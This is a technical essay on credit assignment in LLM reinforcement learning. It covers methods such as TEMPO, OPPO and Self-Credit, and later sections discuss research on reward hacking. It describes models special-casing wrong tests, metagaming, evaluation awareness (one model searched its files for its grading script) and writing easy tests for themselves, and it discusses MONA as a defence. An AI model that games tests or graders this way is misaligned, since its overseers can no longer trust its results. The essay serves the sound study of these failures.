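Three later methods replace the extra continuations with information the trainer already has or can compute quickly.

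#### Prefixes that several responses share

TEMPO, the method in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, uses the group of responses that GRPO samples anyway. Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words, so together they form a tree. TEMPO estimates the value of a prefix as the average reward of all the responses that start with it, and sets the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ to

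$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The first part is GRPO's uniform credit. The difference in values is zero unless responses in the group diverge at that token. Averaged over many groups, it is proportional to the true advantage, because each response's effect on its own baseline only rescales the result, as in GRPO.

Suppose the group has four responses, two of them correct. If the example response first differs from the other three at its fifth token, the value jumps from 0.5 to 1 at that token, which gets an advantage of 2. Every later token gets 1, including the remark and the insight, because no other response shares their prefix. TEMPO would give the insight extra credit only if another response had matched all 399 tokens before it. In long responses, the extra credit therefore falls mostly on the opening words.

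Even so, TEMPO beat GRPO by 1.8 to 7.5 points on all six tests in the paper, three in mathematics and three in medicine, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On MATH, the smaller model went from 82.4% to 87.0% and the larger from 87.6% to 91.0%. The paper doesn't separate the effect of finding useful branches from the effect of giving more weight to early ones.

#### Adding the answer to the prompt

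Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, start from the same consequence of Bayes' rule as the TPPO critic. Each token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in correct responses to its probability in wrong ones. OPPO estimates that ratio without a critic. It scores the finished response a second time with the correct answer $y^*$ added to the prompt, and computes

$$b_t = \frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, y^*)}{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \text{logit}\, V(s_{t+1}) = \text{logit}\, V(s_t) + \log b_t$$

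The scorer $\hat\pi$ can be the model in training or a stronger one. A token's credit is the resulting change in $V$. If the ratios are exact, the credits in a response sum to the reward minus the starting value, as TD errors do.

OPPO divides by the token's ordinary probability instead of its probability in wrong responses. For the insight, the exact ratio is 9, but OPPO's would be 1.8 even with a perfect numerator. That raises the value from 0.5 to only 0.64, so the insight gets 0.14 credit instead of 0.4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is weakest near a value of 0.5.

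The remark gets zero credit if seeing the answer doesn't change how likely the model is to write it. But a model that sees the answer in its prompt might well talk more about grading, or less, and OPPO would treat that change as evidence about success. Another rule ties the sign of each token's credit to the outcome, so a harmful step in a correct response can't get negative credit.

OPPO needs one extra pass through the text and no further sampling. In tests on Qwen3 and Phi models, it beat three other methods, including GRPO, by up to 6.0 points on AMC 2023 and 5.2 on AIME 2024. The AIME gain equals about one and a half of the test's 30 problems. The gains grew with response length.

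#### Scoring a response under opposite verdicts

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested whether such changes in probability are related to correctness. They took 400 responses to 100 mathematics questions and scored every token under three prompts: the original, one describing the solution as correct and flawless, and one describing it as wrong and incoherent.

If the changes tracked correctness, a token that became more likely under praise should have become less likely under condemnation. Between 82% and 85% of tokens barely changed in probability under either verdict. About a tenth changed under both, and 91% to 96% of those changed in the same direction. The largest changes were in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical operators hardly changed. Three other pairs of prompts, including one that affirmed or denied the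 right answer, led to the same conclusions.

This weakens the case for OPPO but doesn't refute it. Comparing the two verdicts would cancel the change they share. OPPO instead compares a prompt containing the answer with one that doesn't, so its ratio still includes any effect of merely adding information. He and colleagues did not test OPPO itself.

Their own method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), lowers the weight of tokens that react strongly to either verdict and rescales the rest so that the response keeps its total credit. They report that CSCR consistently beat GRPO on mathematics problems with long reasoning, and that large reductions in weight made training unstable.

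CSCR's weight depends on which word the model wrote, so updates to tokens that don't affect the answer no longer cancel on average. Suppose the model has found the insight and writes "therefore" or "so" with equal probability, and the choice doesn't affect the answer. With a baseline of 0.5, both words get +0.4 on average under uniform credit. If CSCR halves the weight of "therefore", that word gets +0.2, and the average push on it is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.05. After a missed insight, the push is +0.05. Averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove either push.

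CSCR's weighting is also hard to reconcile with the entropy results in the previous section. Wang and colleagues got better results by training only on high-entropy tokens, often words like "wait", while He and colleagues got better results by giving such words less credit. Either the gains depend on details of each set-up or these words matter less than both accounts suggest.

#### The four methods on the running example

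| Method | Source of the signal | Extra computation | Credit for the insight | Credit for the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | rewards of new continuations | K continuations per step | 0.4 on average | 0 on average |
| TEMPO | responses that share a prefix | almost none | 1, or 2 if a failed response branches off there | 1 |
| OPPO | scores with the answer in the prompt | one pass | 0.14 with a perfect numerator | 0 if the answer doesn't affect its wording |
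| CSCR | scores under opposite verdicts | two passes | about 1 | about 1, less for sensitive words |

Only the credits for TEMPO and CSCR include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so credits can be meaningfully compared only within a row. The published accuracies can't be ranked either, because the four papers used different models, training problems, response lengths and computing budgets, and TEMPO's version of GRPO already included several of DAPO's changes that VinePPO's version lacked. Zhang, who surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment, also avoids ranking their results.

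### Agents that act over many turns

VinePPO's restarts don't carry over directly to agents, because pasting a transcript back in does not restore the files or web pages the agent was working with.

#### When credit can be identified

Zhang shows that comparing an action with a substitute gives an unbiased estimate of the action's credit if the trainer first restores the complete state and then runs both branches under the same rules. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce noise without changing the credit being estimated. That credit depends on the substitute and on the policy used for the rest of the attempt.

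Zhang's coin-flip example shows that text alone can fail to reveal even the sign of an action's credit. The agent always takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, so the records never show what the other action would have done. If action 1 would also have succeeded on tails and action 0 would have failed on heads, the credit of action 1 is +0.5. If action 1 would have failed on tails and action 0 would have succeeded on heads, it is −0.5. If the trainer could restore the state, including the coin flip, and force the other action, a few attempts would determine the sign.

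Learning from past records without restoring earlier states requires two further assumptions. The choice of action must not depend on anything hidden that also affects the reward, and the agent must sometimes take each action. The coin example violates the first assumption. Zhang treats critics, judges and reward models as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations.

Even for plain text, pasting the prefix back in isn't the same as resuming the original run, because the model's stored intermediate calculations and the random sampler's state may differ. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much they vary. Of the 42 papers in the survey's detailed audit, 27 involve agents, but only 10 propose a mechanism that deals with hidden state.

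#### Credit from the agent's own citations

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) assigns credit without restoring states. It trains agents that search through documents over many turns. When the transcript gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier turns that held important evidence. Those citations determine which turns get extra credit.

An agent could cite everything, so the method compares citations across the group of attempts at the same question. It matches turns that did similar things, such as searches that returned mostly the same documents, and multiplies GRPO's advantage as follows.

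| The cited turn | In a successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| cited in at least two successes and no failures | largest boost | does not arise |
| cited in both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| cited in at least two failures and no successes | does not arise | penalty weight, 1 or more |
| any other cited turn | ordinary boost | 1 |

Turns without a citation keep a weight of 1. Summaries and final answers in successful attempts count as cited automatically.

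On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult multi-step searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 points with Qwen3-32B. The test set has 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five more correct answers. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two tests of open-ended research. In the ablations, the comparison across attempts mattered at both model sizes, especially the extra penalty for turns shared by failed attempts.

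Self-Credit measures a turn's correlation with success, not whether it caused the success, and its rule favors any turn the agent cites. Suppose the agent cites a useless turn that has no match in other attempts, half of all attempts succeed, and the ordinary boost is 1.5. The turn gets +1.5 in successes and −1 in failures, an average of +0.25, compared with zero under uniform credit. The same weight applies to the agent's reasoning in that turn, so useless reasoning next to a cited search is reinforced too.

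#### Other sources of per-step credit

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a tool call's contribution more directly. It trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or zoom in on them. During training, the model answers once just before the tool call and once after seeing the result. The call's credit is the change in correctness, so it is positive for a crop that turns a wrong answer right, negative for one that turns a right answer wrong and zero otherwise.

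*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model instead of an answer checker. The judge writes criteria for each task, marks each attempt as passing or failing each one, and names the steps responsible. A step in a successful attempt gets credit according to the share of its criteria that passed. When the criteria adapted during training, this per-step credit raised success on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks across apps, from 82.1% to 85.3%. With fixed criteria, it raised success on the normal test set by 0.8 points and lowered it on the harder one by 1.1. Steps that the judge never mentions get an average weight, so idle steps still receive credit.

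### Whether good credit needs step-by-step labels

The methods so far derive credit for each step from the final reward. In process supervision, people or models instead label every step as good or bad. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported that process supervision beat supervision by final outcomes on MATH once there were enough labels, even when both were judged only by final answers. The paper also discusses earlier work on school mathematics in which the two approaches had similar error rates, though process supervision needed less data.

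Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome data is fundamentally less informative. They take a fixed set of $n$ attempts with only total rewards, and search a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to those totals. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the return $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ predicted by the learned function $\hat r$ is close to the true return $J(\pi)$:

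$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data does. Learning from step-level rewards also requires data in proportion to $C$ in the worst case, so the amounts of data the two kinds of supervision need differ by at most a power of $H$.

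This is surprising because a learned function might overrate an early step of an attempt and underrate a later one by the same amount, and the total would still be right. The proof relies on many attempts passing through the same state. If different beginnings lead to a state and different endings follow it, the errors before and after can't cancel in every combination.

A language model's state is the entire text so far, so each state can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues note, in their analysis of a related method called DPO, that covering states therefore amounts to covering whole responses. This is a demanding condition, because if a new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. Process supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither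 guarantee is very informative for realistic amounts of data. The extra factor also matters, since reaching the same error under the bound requires data in proportion to $H^3$, which is a billion for 1,000 steps.

The theorem therefore removes one argument for step labels, that final outcomes lack the necessary information, but it doesn't show that the labels are useless in practice. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap probably comes from the algorithms. Uniform credit is consistent with this, since its average update is already correct and finer credit mainly reduces noise.

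They also prove that the advantages under any fixed policy $\mu$ can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. If another policy $\pi$ writes the response, the advantages along it add up on average to $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, and $J(\mu)$ is a constant. In VinePPO, continuations from an older model would therefore still define a valid reward. Action-values don't have this property. In the running example, every idle token after the insight has an advantage of zero but an action-value of 0.9, so a model that collected action-values as rewards could get more reward by padding its answer.

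### Exact credit and reasoning about the grader

With exact advantages, training no longer strengthens idle deliberation just because it appears in a response with a right answer. The advantage of the remark about grading averages zero whether the response succeeds or fails.

Like GAE and GRPO, VinePPO still reinforces a remark that helps the model exploit the grader. If the remark raises the chance of reward from 0.5 to 0.9, it gets +0.4, the same as an insight that raises the chance by that much. VinePPO concentrates credit on the remark, whereas uniform credit would give the same amount to the other 950 tokens in each response, so with VinePPO the model could learn the trick from fewer responses.

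VinePPO uses only the final reward, so it adds nothing new to exploit. Methods that get credit from another signal give the model a way to exploit that signal. An agent under Self-Credit can gain by choosing its citations, and one under DRACO by writing steps that impress the judge. Feng and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which a model states its conclusion early so that a probe will pick it up. Taking the difference between the two answers' scores removes the benefit, because the early conclusion raises both equally. But if the checker accepts a wrong answer only after the tool call, TACO would still credit that call as useful.

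## Training only on honest answers whose reasoning mentioned cheating

The proof that useless reasoning gets no credit on average assumes that the model trains on responses it wrote under the same prompt. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) used different prompts for writing and for training. They had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the honest solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them under a neutral prompt. On new problems from the same set, the model then cheated more often than before training.

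### One wrong test in every problem

In each problem, the model has to write a short function and sees a few test cases, one of which has the wrong expected output. For example, one function should return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gives 20 as the expected output for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, the model has to special-case its solution, for instance by adding a rule that returns 20 for exactly those inputs. Any such solution counts as a hack.

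Researchers usually attribute reward hacking to training rewards that wrongly favored hacks. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner asked whether a model could learn to hack when no hack was ever rewarded.

The experiment began with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem, told it to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution to pass incorrect tests" and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. A second language model classified 28% of the solutions as hacks.

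The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one at random from those judged honest. If every answer had a 28% chance of being a hack, all ten would be hacks about three times in a million. This method therefore drops few problems except those where the model hacks nearly every time. Azarbal also read many of the answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final training set had 146 answers.

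Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the system prompt removed, which the post calls re-contextualized training. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same kind of answers with the system prompt left in, which they call standard training.

### How often the models hacked afterwards

| Answers in the training set | Prompt during training | Hack rate on new problems |
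|---|---|---|
| honest | encourages hacks | lower than before training |
| honest | neutral | significantly higher than before training |
| hacks | encourages hacks | slightly higher than with honest answers and a neutral prompt |
| hacks | neutral | highest of all |

The first row shows the expected result of training a model on its own honest answers. In the second row, the answers were just as honest and only the prompt had changed.

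Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner stress that training on honest answers under a neutral prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. One commenter objected that this comparison is misleading, because the model trained on hacks had a system prompt that asked for them. It could learn to hack when told to, which is weak evidence about how it behaves without such an instruction. Training on hacks under a neutral prompt is a fairer comparison, and it led to more hacking than training on honest answers did.

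The researchers then trained three other OpenAI models on the honest answers from GPT-4o-mini. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But for every model, the neutral prompt led to more hacking than the prompt that encouraged hacks.

### What the honest answers said about the tests

A reader of the post asked to see some of the training data, and the researchers had a language model examine the reasoning in the honest answers.

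| What the reasoning does | Share of honest answers |
|---|---|
| mentions a test case | 50% |
| states an intention to pass the tests | 32% |
| identifies one of the tests as incorrect | 20% |

None of these is proof of bad intent. The tests were part of the problem, so a careful programmer would mention them, and it is good to notice a wrong test. Azarbal drew ten answers at random and rated seven as innocent, one as borderline and two as suspicious.

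In one of the suspicious answers, the model noticed that the expected minimum of 10, 20 and 0 was wrong. It considered adding a conditional rule to work around the error, but decided to write the correct logic first and never added the rule. In the other, the task was to return the largest of three numbers. The model planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but wrote a function that returned the largest. The judge correctly called the code honest, but the reasoning before it was a plan to cheat that the model failed to carry out.

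### Equal credit under a different prompt

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training set. Each token in a kept answer gets an advantage of 1 and each token in a discarded answer gets 0, so the reasoning about tests gets as much credit as the honest code that follows it.

Let $q(a \mid s)$ be the share of kept answers that continue the text $s$ with token $a$. If the trainer could adjust each token's score directly, the average push on that score would be

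$$q(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)$$

so training makes a token more likely if it is more common in the kept answers than in the model's own writing.

Suppose first that the model wrote the answers under the same prompt that the trainer uses. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of an honest answer after token $a$, and $V(s)$ the chance before it. As with hindsight credit, Bayes' rule gives

$$q(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

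The update pushes a token's probability up only if $Q(s,a)$ is greater than $V(s)$, meaning the token made an honest answer more likely. Reasoning that leads toward hacks is less common in the kept answers than in all answers, so training on the kept answers makes that reasoning rarer.

Now suppose the model wrote the answers under another prompt, and mark the quantities under that prompt with a dash. The average push becomes

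$$\underbrace{\pi'(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)}_{\text{difference between prompts}} + \underbrace{\pi'(a \mid s)\left(\frac{Q'(s,a)}{V'(s)} - 1\right)}_{\text{effect of the filter}}$$

The second term works as before. The first term pulls the model toward whatever the other prompt made more common, whether or not it helped.

The 1,000-token response shows how large the first term can be. Suppose the trainer keeps only correct responses. In the last row of the table, the model writes the remark on grading in half its responses under the sampling prompt, but would write it in only 10% under the training prompt.

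| Passage | Share of kept responses | Probability under the training prompt | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| key insight | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| remark, same prompt throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| remark, sampling prompt encourages it | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

When the generation and training prompts differ, training reinforces the useless remark as strongly as the insight. It would stop reinforcing the remark once the model also wrote it in half its responses under the training prompt.

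#### Why a rise in reasoning can raise the hack rate

The hack rate can rise even though the kept answers also taught the model to finish honestly. Some made-up numbers that match the published 28% and 50% show how.

Suppose that under the encouraging prompt, the model mentions the tests in 60% of answers. Of those, 60% are honest, as are 90% of the rest. Then 72% of all answers are honest, and half of the honest answers mention the tests. Under the neutral prompt, suppose the model mentions the tests in only 20% of answers, and hacks in 20% of those and 5% of the rest. Its hack rate is then 8%.

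Training under the encouraging prompt would lower the share of answers that mention the tests from 60% toward 50%. Training under the neutral prompt would raise it from 20% toward 50%. If nothing else changed, the hack rate under the neutral prompt would rise from 8% to 12.5%. If the model also learned the honest endings perfectly, that rate would fall to zero.

Training initially pushes the model harder toward mentioning the tests than toward ending honestly. The average push toward mentioning the tests starts at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The push toward an honest ending after such a mention starts at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because only half the training answers mention the tests and the model already finishes 80% of such answers honestly. A commenter suggested much the same explanation, that the model was already far more likely to write honest code than to reason this way.

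The same reasoning fits the results on other models. If a model hacks in 80% of the answers in which it mentions the tests, the push toward an honest ending starts at 0.4 and outweighs the rest. This may have happened with GPT-4.1. Another commenter expected much longer training to bring the hack rate below where it started, which also follows from these numbers.

But they produce only a small rise. If the trainer could adjust the scores directly, the hack rate would peak at about 8.5% and then decline. The rise could be larger if the model hardly ever mentions the tests under the neutral prompt, or if learning to write about passing tests also makes the network more inclined to pass them by any means. The calculation treats each choice separately, so it would miss the second effect.

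#### What the discarded answers would have taught

The training set had no negative examples. GRPO or PPO would have used the hacks too, with negative advantages. In the invented example, with a baseline of 0.72, an honest answer has an advantage of +0.28 and a hack has −0.72. The average advantage of answers that mention the tests is 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.72 = −0.12. The push on mentioning them is 0.6 × −0.12 = −0.07, which discourages it, even though the prompts differ.

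A baseline equal to the chance of success at a given point in the response removes the difference between prompts at that point. With a single baseline for the whole response, as in GRPO, this holds at the start but not after a step that changes the chance of success. A useless remark that the sampling prompt encourages would then be reinforced if it follows the key insight and discouraged if it follows a missed one. The experiment therefore shows what can happen with filtered fine-tuning, and the effect could well be weaker in ordinary reinforcement learning with mismatched prompts.

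### Hidden signals and other explanations

Hacking may not have spread only through the reasoning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with that trait, even though the text seems unrelated to it. This works mainly when the two models share a base model. The prompt that encouraged hacking might have left traces of this kind throughout the answers, including in the honest code.

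The answers from GPT-4o-mini also affected models with a different base, in which the neutral prompt always led to more hacking than the encouraging one. Hidden signals in the answers should not affect those models, so Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner conclude that subliminal learning cannot explain everything, though it may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

Only training under the encouraging prompt teaches a model to resist an instruction to hack, which could explain some of the difference in results between the two prompts. The rise in GPT-4o's hack rate above its starting point is stronger evidence that the reasoning has an effect, because learning to resist the encouraging prompt would not cause that rise.

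Several readers asked for a version that trains the model on the code alone. One guessed that most of the increase would vanish without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that the experiment would be valuable. She also considered choosing answers that didn't mention the tests. She predicted that if this halved the share of answers mentioning them, the effect would shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models. Her predictions imply that hidden signals matter more when the model trains on its own answers.

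Azarbal later commented on a related experiment, in which stricter filters on the reasoning reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. She wrote that both routes probably operate. A second model could rewrite all the reasoning to remove hidden signals, but she thought the routes would still be hard to separate because much of any hidden signal would be in the reasoning itself.

One reader doubted that a language model could remove every hack. Azarbal replied that 146 answers were few enough to check by hand. She added that she had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two given solutions and no judge was needed.

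The other reply disputes the claim that the training and test data came from the same distribution. The problems did, but the filter removed every hack from the training answers, and nothing filtered the model's answers at test time. I think this objection is right, and the prompt is a second shift, since the model wrote the training answers under an instruction that was absent both in training and in the neutral test. The result therefore isn't an exception to the proof about average updates. It is no less interesting for that, because anyone who trains on selected outputs introduces the shift that filtering causes.

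### Does reward strengthen the computations that led to it?

Turner had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behavior. He took the result as support for a view he has held since 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it rather than giving the model a goal to pursue. Training rewarded honest code, but in Turner's words it often "reinforced the system for the wrong reasons", because the model had sometimes considered cheating in its reasoning before writing that code. He concludes that how a trained model turns out depends on which intermediate computations get rewarded as well as on which outputs do.

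Oliver Daniels replied that researchers had long discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, such as one that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. One reply in the thread objected to describing such models as maximizing reward, because a model selected for scoring well doesn't necessarily try to push its score ever higher. Another commenter saw the result as a consequence of how policy gradients work and credited Turner with explaining this to safety researchers.

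In a more technical reply, a commenter distinguished the claim that training on an answer makes its written reasoning more likely from the claim that it strengthens the internal computation that caused the model to write the answer. The commenter thought the experiment tested the first claim, whereas Turner's earlier writing was about the second. The first can be true without the second, because the gradient favors whichever parameter changes most quickly raise the probability of the sampled tokens, and those need not be changes to the parameters that originally produced the tokens.

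For written reasoning, the first claim follows directly from uniform credit. But "led to" can mean "came before" or "caused", and the two meanings imply different results when a model is trained on its own samples. "Came before" describes a single update, while "caused" describes the average over many updates with an unbiased rule. Turner's conclusion requires "came before" to hold in the long run, which it did here because of the mismatch between prompts.

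If reward always strengthened whatever came before it, preventing the effect would require trainers to police the reasoning even when the final answers were perfectly labelled. Azarbal noted that her results seem to support training against suspicious reasoning, but many safety researchers warn against that because a model may learn to hide its intentions while still acting on them. Sampling and training under the same prompt avoids this particular problem without a monitor.

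### Reversing the prompts

If a mismatch between prompts can teach hacking, the opposite mismatch should discourage it. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues tried this two months later in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They sampled responses under a neutral prompt or one that discouraged misbehavior, then trained on them under a more permissive prompt.

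In one test, users gave GPT-4.1-mini a task along with a crude measure of success, such as a count of keywords. The reward came from a judge that applied that measure, so it favored responses that gamed it. The trainer sampled 50 responses per task and fine-tuned the model on the best. When the sampling and training prompts were the same, gaming increased, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. When only the training prompt invited the model to overfit to the measure, gaming fell below its starting level.

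The two terms in the formula above have opposite effects here. The filter tends to increase gaming, because gamed responses score higher. The difference between prompts tends to reduce it, because the model gamed less under the sampling prompt than it would have under the training prompt. Gaming fell, which implies that the second effect was larger.

The method also worked with GRPO in a test on deception, where the reward depended partly on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. When the detector caught 95%, ordinary training did better, lowering the rate of deceptive responses from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for training with mismatched prompts. In some tests, the mismatch also made the models worse at following instructions in general.

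### Does this explain hacking in frontier models?

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner say that this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models hack today. Nobody trains those models on answers written under an instruction to cheat and then removes the instruction. The researchers consider flawed rewards a likely cause, as did METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Azarbal later added that hacking could also arise when a model learns persistence from accurate rewards and then applies it in the wrong place.

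They also worry, more broadly, that any training procedure that makes a model reason more about hacking could make it hack more, however well the reward detects hacks. A commenter asked which procedures would increase such reasoning without rewarding hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning may be one.

#### Evaluation awareness in OpenAI's training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that a model was mentioning far more often that it might be in an alignment test. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) traces this increase to one part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, a reasoning model. That part aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of responses with such remarks on alignment evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6%.

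The post also counts metagaming, a broader kind of reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, from outside the task's story. The remark on grading in the 1,000-token response is a mild example. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capabilities evaluations, and later training runs showed the same trend. In one scenario it rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo, describes the late version of the model searching its files for the script that would grade it.

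Unlike in the coding experiment, the model learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, so the increase could mean that reasoning about graders raised its reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya lean toward this explanation and call metagaming a broadly useful kind of reasoning. Over training, awareness of the test grew in a scenario where a high score would block the model's deployment, but not in a version where a low score would. This suggests that the reasoning responds to incentives, but it doesn't show that the reasoning earned reward in training.

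The figures can't settle the cause, for several reasons.

The 2% and 20.6% come from alignment evaluations. The model did not train on such tasks, so no remark in those evaluations received credit. The increase must have come from something the model learned elsewhere. Remarks about alignment tests stayed at zero on the capabilities evaluations. Training may have strengthened a habit, such as checking what a task requires, that shows up as suspicion in scenarios that look like tests.

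The post doesn't describe the rule that assigned credit, so a bias like those from length averaging or clipping is also possible. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the trend recurred in later runs. When asked, the model didn't get much better at telling real conversations from evaluations, so the change seems to be in how often it raises the subject, not in its ability to tell them apart.

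The figures don't show that this reasoning led to worse behavior either. In one scenario, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but ended about where it began. The rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed across the training tasks stayed very low. Thinking about graders could still have helped the model, since guessing what a hidden test checks can also help it write correct code.

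Hobbhahn reports a result similar to that of the coding experiment. In a short training run meant to reduce scheming, the researchers removed every transcript in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated, but the awareness still increased. He takes this as a sign that evaluation awareness emerges by default in reinforcement learning. However, the filter worked on the visible text, so the increase could have come from reasoning that helped earn reward or from a habit that spread from the remaining transcripts.

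The trainer could test directly whether reasoning about the grader raises reward on the training tasks. It could stop a response just before the model starts this reasoning, sample continuations with and without it, and compare their rewards, much as VinePPO does for steps in a proof. If the rewards were the same, credit for usefulness could not explain the increase. If they differed, the trainer would still need to find out whether the reasoning helped the model do the task or helped it satisfy the grader without doing the task.

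## MONA: stopping credit between the steps of a task

Under every rule described so far, a reward can strengthen the steps that came before it, either directly or through a critic. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) prevents this between steps in tasks where the model acts, the environment responds and the model acts again. It trains each step only on that step's own reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic because it ignores rewards from later steps, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

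MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, a model might write itself an easy exam and then pass it. Ordinary training reinforces writing the easy exam because the reward for passing is also credited to that earlier step. Methods that measure each turn's contribution would reinforce it faster.

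### The two objectives

At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA each favor the action with the highest value of

$$\text{ordinary:} \quad r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:} \quad r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in the first line removes the sum and leaves only the reward for the current step. MONA uses this discount factor of 0 between steps, which makes it short-sighted, and then adds the approval.

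A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from the environment, so it can contain many tokens. In the coding experiment below, a step could be up to 4,096 tokens long. If the discount factor were 0 between tokens as well as between steps, only the last token of each step would receive credit. Instead, the trainer collects complete attempts, cuts each one into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and applies the usual policy gradient. Every token in a step can still receive credit from that step's reward.

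With one advantage per episode, as in GRPO, every token in a step receives the same credit. But Farquhar and colleagues trained a second language model to estimate values, and parts of their algorithm are proprietary, so the tokens in a step may have received different amounts.

### The 1,000-token response in two steps

Suppose the model writes the first 400 tokens of the example response, up to and including the key insight, and then calls a tool. It writes the other 600 tokens after the tool returns its result. The overseer reads the first step and, without seeing what happens next, gives its estimate of the chance of success as approval. The reward of 1 arrives at the end of the second step.

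The table shows the credit after a correct answer. The baseline is 0.5 for ordinary training and for the first step under MONA. For the second step under MONA, it is 0.9, the chance of success once the model has found the insight.

| Token | What the model writes | Ordinary, uniform credit | MONA, overseer recognizes the insight | MONA, overseer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | remark on grading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
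| 400 | key insight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 900 | rest of the solution | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | last token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the overseer recognizes the insight, the remark on grading still gets as much credit as the insight in this response, because both are in the same step. On average the remark gets no credit, as under GRPO, because it doesn't change the approval. But an overseer who dislikes such remarks can lower the approval when they appear. If the model makes the remark half the time and the overseer lowers the approval by 0.1 each time, the remark's average credit is −0.05. Ordinary training that rewards only the answer doesn't penalize the remark in this way.

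When the final answer is wrong, ordinary training gives every token −0.5, including the tokens that express the insight. MONA still gives the first step +0.4, because the overseer approved it before the mistake. But if the overseer misses the insight, the model never learns to look for it, no matter how many correct answers follow.

### A model that wrote its own tests

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases from the description of a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how well the set covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

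Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to be a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement. They trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They ran each method ten times with the same rewards, and the methods differed only in whether the program's reward flowed back to the tests.

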